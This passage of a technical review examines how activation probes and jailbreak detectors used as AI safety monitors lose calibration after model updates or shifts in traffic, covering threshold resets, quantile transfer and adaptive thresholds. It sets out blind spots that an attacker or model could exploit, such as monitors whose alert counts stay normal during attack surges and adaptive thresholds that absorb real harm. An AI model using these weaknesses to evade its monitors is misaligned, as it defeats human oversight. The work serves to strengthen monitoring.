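- Quantile transfer uses unlabelled traffic. If the old threshold was at the top 1.7% of traffic scores before the update, the new threshold is at the top 1.7% afterwards.
- Re-standardisation gives each feature that the probe reads a new mean and standard deviation, much like the re-estimated normalisation of image networks.
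- Realignment maps the new activations back to the old ones, using prompts that have passed through both models. A ridge map is a regularised linear regression. A Procrustes map may only rotate or reflect the activations, after which the old probe reads them.

The table gives the resulting false-positive rate divided by its target of 1% for the nine raw-text cells. A value of 1 means the rate equals the target.

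| Repair | Reference sample | Rate divided by target |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold re-set | Stored benign prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Threshold re-set | Fresh benign prompts | 0.96 to 1.02 |
| Quantile transfer | Traffic, 1% harmful before and after | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| Quantile transfer | Traffic, 1% harmful before and 5% after | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Re-standardisation | Training prompts, half of them harmful | 1.01 to 1.71 |
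| Re-standardisation | Traffic, 1% harmful | 4.7 to 24.4 |
| Realignment, ridge | Stored benign prompts | Off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cells |
| Realignment, Procrustes | Stored benign prompts | Off by more than a factor of 1.5 in six cells |

The threshold re-set is clearly the best of these at restoring the false-positive rate, but its figures are averages over 200 random divisions of the benign prompts, and an operator has only one sample. If the threshold is the tenth-highest of 1,000 benign scores, the true false-positive rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of samples. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which is about adversarial-example detectors, states the usual guarantee that the false-positive rate is at most the target on average over calibration samples, if future benign inputs are exchangeable with the calibration ones. An operator who wants the limit to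 hold with 95% confidence needs Tong and colleagues' stricter rule, which takes the fifth-highest score.

*The Base Case* (2026), another anonymous submission, now under review at ACL Rolling Review, reports similar results. According to Shire and Kim, it tests probes carried between successive versions of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, with thresholds set for 5% false positives. The probes' rankings survive the updates, but their thresholds drift, though less when the model being updated has already had post-training than when it is a base model. Resetting the threshold on benign inputs restores the 5% rate only if those inputs come from the population on which the operator validated the old threshold. A contaminated reference sample can also stop the reset from working, so operators have to control who can change the sample.

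**Quantile transfer and prevalence.** Quantile transfer works while the share of harmful prompts stays constant, but it fails badly when attacks become more common, because it fixes the total number of flags. The text monitor flags 1.74% of traffic in normal conditions. If harmful prompts rise to 5% of traffic and the operator still flags only 1.74%, the monitor can't catch more than 1.74/5, or 35%, of them, however good its ranking is. It actually catches 34%, down from 75%. Re-centring on the mean score would have reduced the share caught by only about 4 percentage points in the same conditions.

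Shire and Kim measured the same ceiling on detection. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, detection under quantile transfer was 20.5% to 22.9% on one set of prompts and about 32% on the other. At a harmful share of 25%, it was below 7% in every condition tested. An operator would see a normal number of alerts in all of these cases.

Re-standardisation causes a related error in the other direction. The old feature means come from training prompts, half of them harmful, so they lie midway between the two classes, while the means of ordinary traffic lie close to those of the benign prompts. In the text monitor, the average score is 1.5 for a balanced sample and 0.03 for ordinary traffic, so re-standardising on traffic raises every score by about 1.5 and the false-positive rate to about 20%. Using a reference sample of only benign prompts has the same effect. In eight of the nine cells,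 re-standardising on traffic was worse than leaving the probe unchanged.

### Why restoring false positives need not restore detection

Resetting the threshold uses only benign scores, so it doesn't account for changes in the harmful ones. In the example with the wider spread, suppose the harmful scores also move up by 0.5 and their standard deviation grows to 1.2. At the old threshold, the monitor catches 84% of harmful prompts but flags 6.4% of benign ones. Raising the threshold to 3.29 brings false positives back to 1%, but detection falls to 57%. This is below the original 75% because the two classes now overlap more.

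Shire and Kim saw a milder version of this after the Mistral base-to-instruct update. After the re-set, detection was 35.1% on one set of prompts, down from 39.6% before the update, and 62.6% on the other, down from 71.3%. In the remaining raw-text cells, detection stayed near or above its old level.

Lowering the threshold should recover most of the detection lost in the update that cut it to 36.5%. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, AUROCs of 0.978 and 0.973 correspond to detection rates only about 4 points apart at a false-positive rate of 1%.

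### Duan's different verdict

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, reached quite different conclusions about the damage and the repair. The benchmark uses two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, with probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and whether a request calls for refusal. Duan froze the probes and applied twelve updates to the models. Some were quantisations, which store a model's numbers with fewer bits, and the others were LoRA fine-tunes. The results cover 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training sample. A probe counts as stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70, the two criteria that Shire and Kim combined into their AUROC rule.

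Quantisation had very little effect by this measure. Only 1.9% of the quantised combinations had a drop of 0.05, and none ended below 0.70. After LoRA fine-tuning, 43% had such a drop and 14% ended below 0.70. Fine-tuning an already quantised model led to large drops in 54%. The results depended heavily on the probe's task, with large drops in 57% of the combinations for personal information and 8% of those for refusal.

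Duan fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones on unlabelled prompts. This repaired all 111 stale combinations in a separate set of 216. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70. That criterion is not very demanding, but typical results were much better. The best AUROC for personal information was between 0.853 and 0.861 after repair, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps built from random rotations or mismatched prompts failed, so the repairs did not succeed merely because the criterion was easy to meet.

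By Duan's criteria, none of Shire and Kim's 18 cells is stale, although the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved in 11 of them. The main reason is that the two studies measure different things. A constant offset does not change AUROC, and Duan did not report the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold. The finding that quantisation is nearly harmless therefore applies only to the ranking. *Frozen Input-Harm Probes Under Compression* (2026), an anonymous submission under review for ICLR 2027 that Shire and Kim cite, gives reason for caution about other kinds of compression. It reports that removing two of every four weights lowered the share of prompts that a frozen probe flagged at a fixed threshold. Subtracting the compressed model's average activations from the probe's inputs reversed most of the resulting loss of detection, which supports re-centring.

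The same difference in measurement explains the differing conclusions about realignment. Shire and Kim's realigned probes all kept their AUROC, as Duan's results would predict, but so did the frozen probes. After realignment, the false-positive rate at the old threshold was usually still wrong. The ridge map may have performed poorly because regularised regression pulls its outputs towards their average. If this reduces the benign scores' standard deviation from 1 to 0.85, a threshold meant to flag 1% of benign prompts flags 0.3%, while the order of the prompts hardly changes. Shire and Kim's tests of this explanation gave mixed results. In any case, an operator who realigns the activations still has to measure the false-positive rate afterwards.

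AUROC itself fell further in Duan's experiments, so measurement doesn't explain the whole difference. The median change under LoRA was −0.037, compared with about −0.009 in Shire and Kim's fine-tunes. Shire and Kim point out that the studies differ in model, data, task and amount of training, but they don't explain the gap. Nearly half of Duan's large drops were in the probes for personal information, a task Shire and Kim did not test.

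Duan also measured how much detection changed with the false-positive rate held at 1%, as an ideal threshold re-set would do. The median loss over all updates was 10 percentage points for harmful requests and nearly 12 for high-stakes situations, although the median AUROC for the latter fell by only 0.014. These figures are noisy because the test sets contain at most about 150 benign prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate is only one or two prompts. Still, they suggest that re-setting the threshold will often not be enough after fine-tuning. Realignment can help in such cases because it changes the ranking of prompts.

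Checking every probe after every update may take a lot of work, so Duan trained a model to predict which probes would lose the most AUROC, using only information available before testing the updated model. When 30% of the probes could be rechecked, choosing them by the model's predictions caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did. But AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks examples, and ranking barely worsened in Shire and Kim's cells, so the model would have had almost nothing to predict there.

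### Calibrating the whole range of scores

A threshold re-set repairs one threshold, but organisations often attach several actions to the same score. They might block an input at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, for example, and send it to a reviewer at 1%. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, describes a method from the network company Cisco that re-sets all the thresholds together. After each release, the operator sorts the new model's scores on benign inputs. The k-th highest of n scores corresponds to a false-positive rate of approximately k/n. The method interpolates between these points and converts each raw score into a calibrated one on a fixed logarithmic scale:

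| Calibrated score | Share of benign inputs at or above it |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% |

A rule that blocks everything above 0.50 then keeps the same meaning after every update, even if the raw score behind it changes completely. Raw scores can be very uneven. In Berlin's test on credit-card fraud, the raw threshold was 0.0207 for 0.1% and 0.9993 for 0.01%.

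Low false-positive rates take many benign examples. By the normal approximation, 95% of estimates of a rate p lie within about 2√(p/n) of it when p is small. If the error may be at most a fraction r of the rate, then

n ≈ 4/(r²p).

Estimating a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 benign inputs, and a 0.1% rate takes 64,000. With Shire and Kim's 1,000 prompts, the margin of error for a 1% rate is about 63% of its value.

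Berlin fitted the calibration on 59,706 legitimate transactions and tested it on another 139,315. The false-positive rates were within 2.3% of their targets for targets down to 0.1%, and within 7.2% at 0.01%. The 0.01% result is based on only 13 transactions, so the close agreement there is partly luck. The test used a single fraud detector, which was not updated. It shows that the calibration map is accurate on new data from the same source. Keeping thresholds stable across releases requires that accuracy, and also requires collecting suitable benign data for each release.

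Berlin calibrates its scores to false positives because benign traffic changes slowly and is plentiful, while attacks change quickly and are hard to collect. The calibrated score therefore does not measure detection. A model that could no longer catch fraud would be given the same scale, so Berlin compares detection rates separately before a release.

### Measuring detection with old labels

An operator who has kept labelled harmful prompts can make this comparison after a model update without labelling anything new. The labels remain correct because the prompts haven't changed, so the operator only needs to score them with the updated model. With 100 such prompts, a detection rate of 74% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is easily precise enough to reveal a fall to 37% like the one after the Mistral-Instruct update.

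Measuring detection separately for each category of harm can reveal losses that overall rates miss. Shire and Kim altered updates so that detection fell for one category while the overall rates stayed nearly the same. For one category, detection fell by at least 10 points in three of five runs without triggering either the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check. A check on 47 to 99 labelled prompts per category caught all three cases. They designed this check after seeing the results, and none of the altered updates was designed to evade it. The check protects only the categories that the stored prompts cover, and only as long as the prompts stay secret.

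## Jailbreak and hazard detectors on new kinds of input

A safety detector can also fail when users start sending different prompts, even if its language model stays the same. Resetting the threshold on benign prompts from the new traffic restores the false-positive rate, much as it does after a model update. The number of harmful prompts the detector then catches depends on how many still score above benign ones.

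### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Jailbreaks are prompts written to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Researchers often set a jailbreak detector's threshold on benign prompts from a curated data set, which can differ a lot from what real users type. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured the consequences for five detectors on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

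- MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 stored benign and malicious prompts.
- The linear probe learns from the same 1,600 prompts.
- GradSafe compares the model's gradients for a prompt with its gradients for safe and unsafe examples.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations.
- Windowed perplexity, a simple baseline, measures how improbable the text is.

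The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of benign prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then applied the thresholds to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, which collects real users' messages. The table shows the results for Llama-2 before and after they reset the thresholds using other ToxicChat prompts. The detection rates are averages over twelve families of published jailbreaks.

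| Detector | False positives, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | False positives, ToxicChat threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |

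Across the four models, MTK's false-positive rate with the Dolly threshold was between 11.6% and 27.2%. False-positive rates exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model on ToxicChat, and in 19 of 20 on WildChat, another set of real users' prompts. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could produce rates up to about 9%, but most of the combinations on ToxicChat were above that.

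The type of calibration prompt mattered more than the number. MTK had a lower false-positive rate when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated it on small samples from ToxicChat than on equally small samples from Dolly. MTK and the linear probe had used other Dolly prompts as benign examples, so new Dolly prompts received unusually low scores and the threshold ended up too low. Keeping calibration prompts out of the training data is therefore not enough if they come from the same source as that data.

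The new thresholds corrected the false-positive rate, but they also showed that the detectors had caught many jailbreaks only by flagging too many benign prompts. MTK had caught 96.5% of jailbreaks on Llama-2 while flagging nearly a quarter of real users' benign prompts. At a stricter target of 1% false positives, no detector that uses the model's internals caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average. MTK on Llama-3 caught only 17.4% at this target, despite an average AUROC of 0.962. If scores for jailbreaks and benign prompts were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 57%.

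Scores within a jailbreak family can lie very close together, which helps explain the difference. Suppose every jailbreak in a family has the same score and 7% of benign prompts score higher. AUROC is then 0.93, but a threshold that flags 5% of benign prompts catches none of the family, while one that flags 8% catches all of it. MTK came close to this on Llama-2 with the SAA family, where the detection rate rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. An operator who can accept a few more false alarms could catch the whole family, but could not learn this from the benign scores alone.

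Other misses were ranking failures. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.09, so these jailbreaks usually scored below benign prompts. Reversing the scores would raise that AUROC to 0.91, but the operator would need labels to know this, and the reversal would also affect families that the detector already ranks correctly. Windowed perplexity had an average AUROC below 0.6 over all families but caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, so a detector that is poor overall can still be useful alongside a better one.

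Labelled examples of a new kind of jailbreak can also help, but they can reduce detection too. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's stored malicious prompts with prompts resembling SAA and set the threshold again. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who adds such examples therefore has to measure detection again for every family. All of these results are for published jailbreaks that nobody had adapted to the detectors, so detection is probably worse against determined attackers.

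### Probes moved between image benchmarks

A new threshold recovers very little when the ranking itself fails. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. Vision-language models take an image along with the text, and whether a request is dangerous can depend on both. Asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food but hazardous if it shows spoiled food. The researchers used two benchmarks of such requests, VSCBench and MSSBench, training linear probes on one and applying them to the other. They did this in both directions at four layers in each of two models, which gave 16 combinations.

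With thresholds set for 5% false positives on the old benchmark, probes had a false positive rate of 1.7% to 13.6% when moved to MSSBench and 55.0% to 79.5% when moved to VSCBench. Zhang and colleagues then set new thresholds using labelled benign inputs, which brought the rate to between 4.2% and 5.1% for every combination. This was almost guaranteed, because they measured the rate on the same inputs.

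After this repair, detection averaged over the four layers was only 6.4% to 14.4%, compared with 5% for flagging inputs at random. Even with the best threshold chosen from the test labels, it was only 6.9% to 14.8%, whereas probes trained on the new benchmark detected 34.4% to 88.9%. Detection was low because the transferred probes' AUROC had fallen to between 0.48 and 0.67, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 for probes trained on the new benchmark.

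As in the text-monitor example, re-centring, rescaling or any other strictly increasing change of scores leaves the ranking the same. Suppose three benign inputs score 1, 4 and 5, and a hazardous one scores 3. Any threshold that catches the hazardous input also flags the two benign inputs that score higher. If benign and hazardous scores are normally distributed with equal spread and AUROC is 0.55, catching 75% of hazardous inputs means flagging about 69% of benign ones.

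The comparison with newly trained probes exaggerates the loss somewhat. The 88.9% figure comes from a test in which 58.5% of MSSBench's records shared an image with the training data. On images outside the training data, probes trained on the same benchmark detected only 30% to 41%, which is still several times the transferred probes' rate.

The benchmarks may explain why the ranking failed. Each of MSSBench's 578 images keeps the same label whatever the user asks, so a probe can do well without using the request. On unseen images from either benchmark, probes given only the image reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.90, and adding the prompt never raised AUROC by more than 0.017. A probe trained on one benchmark learns which photographs that benchmark labels as dangerous, which may be of little use on another benchmark's photographs.

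Zhang and colleagues also showed that the models' activations contain information about both the scene and the request. They built 600 groups of four inputs by pairing a safe scene and a hazardous scene each with a request to describe it and a request to act on it. Only the request to act on the hazardous scene is unsafe, so a rule that uses the image or the text alone can rank the unsafe input first in at most half of the groups. Probes that used both ranked it first in 95.8% of groups for one model and 93.0% for the other. Probes given separately computed image and text activations reached 93.0% and 85.9%, so the models need not have combined the two for a probe to identify the unsafe input. Better training data might therefore produce a better probe, although success within this data set doesn't guarantee success on another.

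### Whether probes learn wording instead of harm

Text probes may rely on similar shortcuts. Training sets often take harmful prompts from one source and benign prompts from another, so anything that distinguishes the two sources predicts the label. Wording then has the same role as the scanner traces in the two-hospital example. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes for malicious prompts depend on wording.

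Probes were trained on the last layer of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The benign prompts came from the Alpaca instructions and the harmful ones from BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On new prompts from the same sources, accuracy was at least 98.8%. The table shows the range across the seven models on prompts from other sources.

| Harmful prompts used in training | Benign Dolly prompts flagged | HarmBench prompts detected | AdvBench prompts detected |
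|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 12.4% to 20.8% | 10.5% to 30.5% | 12.1% to 43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 4.8% to 11.0% | 0.0% to 7.5% | 0.4% to 15.2% |

At the fixed threshold used for these rates, six of the seven probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a smaller share of the harmful HarmBench prompts than of the benign Dolly prompts. A downward offset common to both sets could explain low detection, but it would not produce this reversal if harmful prompts still ranked clearly above benign ones. The ranking therefore seems to have failed as well, although only a comparison of the full score distributions could show how badly.

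Wang and colleagues ran several controls to find out what the probes had learned. In one, they trained a naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy on prompts from the training sources was between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. This shows that a classifier can do well on the usual test using wording alone, but it doesn't show that the probes do so.

In the second, more direct control, the researchers had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammatical structure, for example by asking how to make bread instead of a bomb. Probes trained on the original harmful prompts still flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions. After GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions to change their structure too, the probes flagged between 0% and 17.3%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, such as questions about how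 to kill a Python process.

The false alarms on harmless rewrites are strong evidence that the probes rely on phrasing. The improvement after paraphrasing is harder to interpret, because these probes label most harmful prompts from unfamiliar sources as benign and might do the same with any unfamiliar phrasing. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts as well would help distinguish the two explanations.

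Changing the probe did little to solve the problem. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all detected fewer than half of AdvBench's prompts, and a small neural network flagged most of the harmless rewrites, as the linear classifiers did. However, three of the models could evidently detect harm that the probes missed, because they classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was safe.

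The training data probably account for part of this. Tehabsim and colleagues' linear probe was trained on three sources of benign prompts, including some chosen to be difficult, and three sources of malicious ones. It caught 40% to 71% of jailbreaks when its threshold was set for 5% false positives on real users' prompts. The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but very narrow training data may have made the probes in *False Sense of Security* unusually fragile.

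### Longer prompts and conversations

Researchers at Google dealt with a more ordinary change in traffic, the length of prompts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the benign set. The table gives the share of attacks missed and the share of benign long prompts flagged. In the red-team set, a language model had rewritten harmful requests to make them harder to detect.

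| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Red-team attacks missed | Benign long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 38.5% | 82.1% |
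| Rolling-means attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The linear probe averages its score over all tokens, which dilutes a short harmful passage. If 100 tokens each score 5 points higher, the average over 900,000 tokens rises by only 0.0006. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it still divides its weight among all of them.

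MultiMax avoids the dilution by using only the highest value that any token reaches on each of several learned features (its heads). But a longer prompt is more likely to contain a high value by chance. Suppose one ordinary token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold. If tokens are independent, a benign prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, and a benign prompt of 900,000 tokens will almost certainly cause one. The rolling-means probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so a single unusual token has less influence. This kept both error rates low on long prompts.

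Part of the drop in performance may have come from a shift in all the scores. On long prompts, the ordinary attention probe missed far more attacks and flagged no benign prompts, as would happen if all scores fell. With MultiMax, both detection and false positives rose. An operator knows how long each prompt is and could set a separate threshold for long ones. The error rates alone don't show how much detection this would recover, because they don't show whether attacks still scored higher than benign prompts.

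Training on long prompts also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. The rolling-means probe did nearly as well with a different architecture and only short training prompts. Neither approach helped much with detecting red-team prompts or multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation gradually becomes malicious. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks, so more data might reduce those misses. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

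A two-stage monitor sent Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain. Its overall error was lower than that of either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars are wide.

For these experiments, the developers chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of error rates on separate validation data, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic and 5 for missed attacks. Raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point therefore counts as much as raising the miss rate by ten. If 1% of prompts are attacks, one missed attack counts about as much as ten false alarms. The validation data contained no long prompts, so the thresholds were not adjusted for them, whereas Cisco's method resets every threshold after each model release.

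### Guarantees on false alarms

An operator may want a limit on false alarms that holds for a whole conversation or answer while the monitor checks it step by step. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, studied a simple monitor that raises an alarm the first time its score crosses a fixed threshold. The operator takes the worst score of each of n safe outputs, as for the text monitor's conversations, and chooses the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

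(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where k is the number of these outputs that the monitor would flag and ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 99 safe outputs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag four of them.

This limits the false-alarm rate only on average over calibration samples. With samples of 99 outputs, the true rate exceeds 5% about 44% of the time if scores are continuous and outputs are independent. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version that holds with high probability. Under Tong and colleagues' rule, 95% confidence would allow the detector to flag only one of the 99 outputs.

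Both versions controlled false alarms in tests on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations. Detection depended on the quality of the score. With a classifier trained for the task, the monitor detected nearly all harmful outputs in one data set. In red-teaming conversations, where it used the general safety classifier Llama Guard, detection stayed below 80%. A more complex method based on sequential betting sometimes detected more unsafe outputs, but detected them later. In the mathematics test, the simple monitor flagged wrong solutions after about half the steps.

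The guarantee requires the calibration outputs and the new ones to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Calibrating on Dolly and then monitoring real users breaks this condition, and MTK's rate was as high as 27.2% against a 5% target. The high-probability version, like Tong and colleagues' rule, also needs independent examples. A shift alarm can warn the operator that exchangeability has probably failed, but the absence of an alarm doesn't establish that it holds.

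Even a valid guarantee covers only the average over all traffic. In one of Gao's tests, a text-based monitor for agents flagged 2.7% of cases with safe attempts. The sample was small, with only two false alarms, but both came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, where the rate was 14.3%. A monitor with a low false-alarm rate can also miss unsafe attempts. In the same test, a monitor that read the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 cases with unsafe attempts at a threshold set for 5% false alarms.

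Some monitors adjust the threshold continuously, so they do not need exchangeability. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) analyses a rule that raises the threshold by η(1 − α) after every alarm and lowers it by ηα after every input without one, where α is the target alarm rate and η sets the speed of adjustment. As long as the threshold stays within fixed bounds, the long-run alarm rate approaches α for any sequence of scores. But the rule counts both correct and false alarms, so it can compensate for a real increase in harm as easily as for a harmless offset.

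Atarmla also calculates how few extra alarms such a change causes. If every score rises permanently by δ, the monitor raises about δ/η extra alarms before it returns to its target. With η = 0.05, a rise of 0.8 produces 16 extra alarms. If the same rise happens gradually over 100,000 inputs, a monitor with a 1% target raises about 1,016 alarms instead of 1,000, which an operator would hardly notice.

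More sophisticated tests cannot fully avoid this problem. Suppose an operator wants the monitor to tolerate ordinary drift of up to v per day in either direction. If ordinary drift lowers scores by v per day while a fault raises them by 2v per day, the observed scores rise by v per day. This looks exactly like permitted drift, so any test that rarely raises an alarm on permitted drift must also rarely raise one for this fault.

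An operator more worried about missed detections can use Schirmer and colleagues' method to limit the miss rate instead. The same formula applies to labelled harmful examples, with k as the number missed. A 5% limit requires at least 19 such examples for the average guarantee, or 59 for 95% confidence. If 1% of prompts are harmful, finding 59 by random sampling requires labelling about 5,900 prompts.

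To catch 95% of harmful prompts, the text monitor would have to flag 8.8% of benign prompts instead of 1%, even in its original conditions. The limit on missed detections holds only while new harmful prompts resemble the labelled ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to write different ones.
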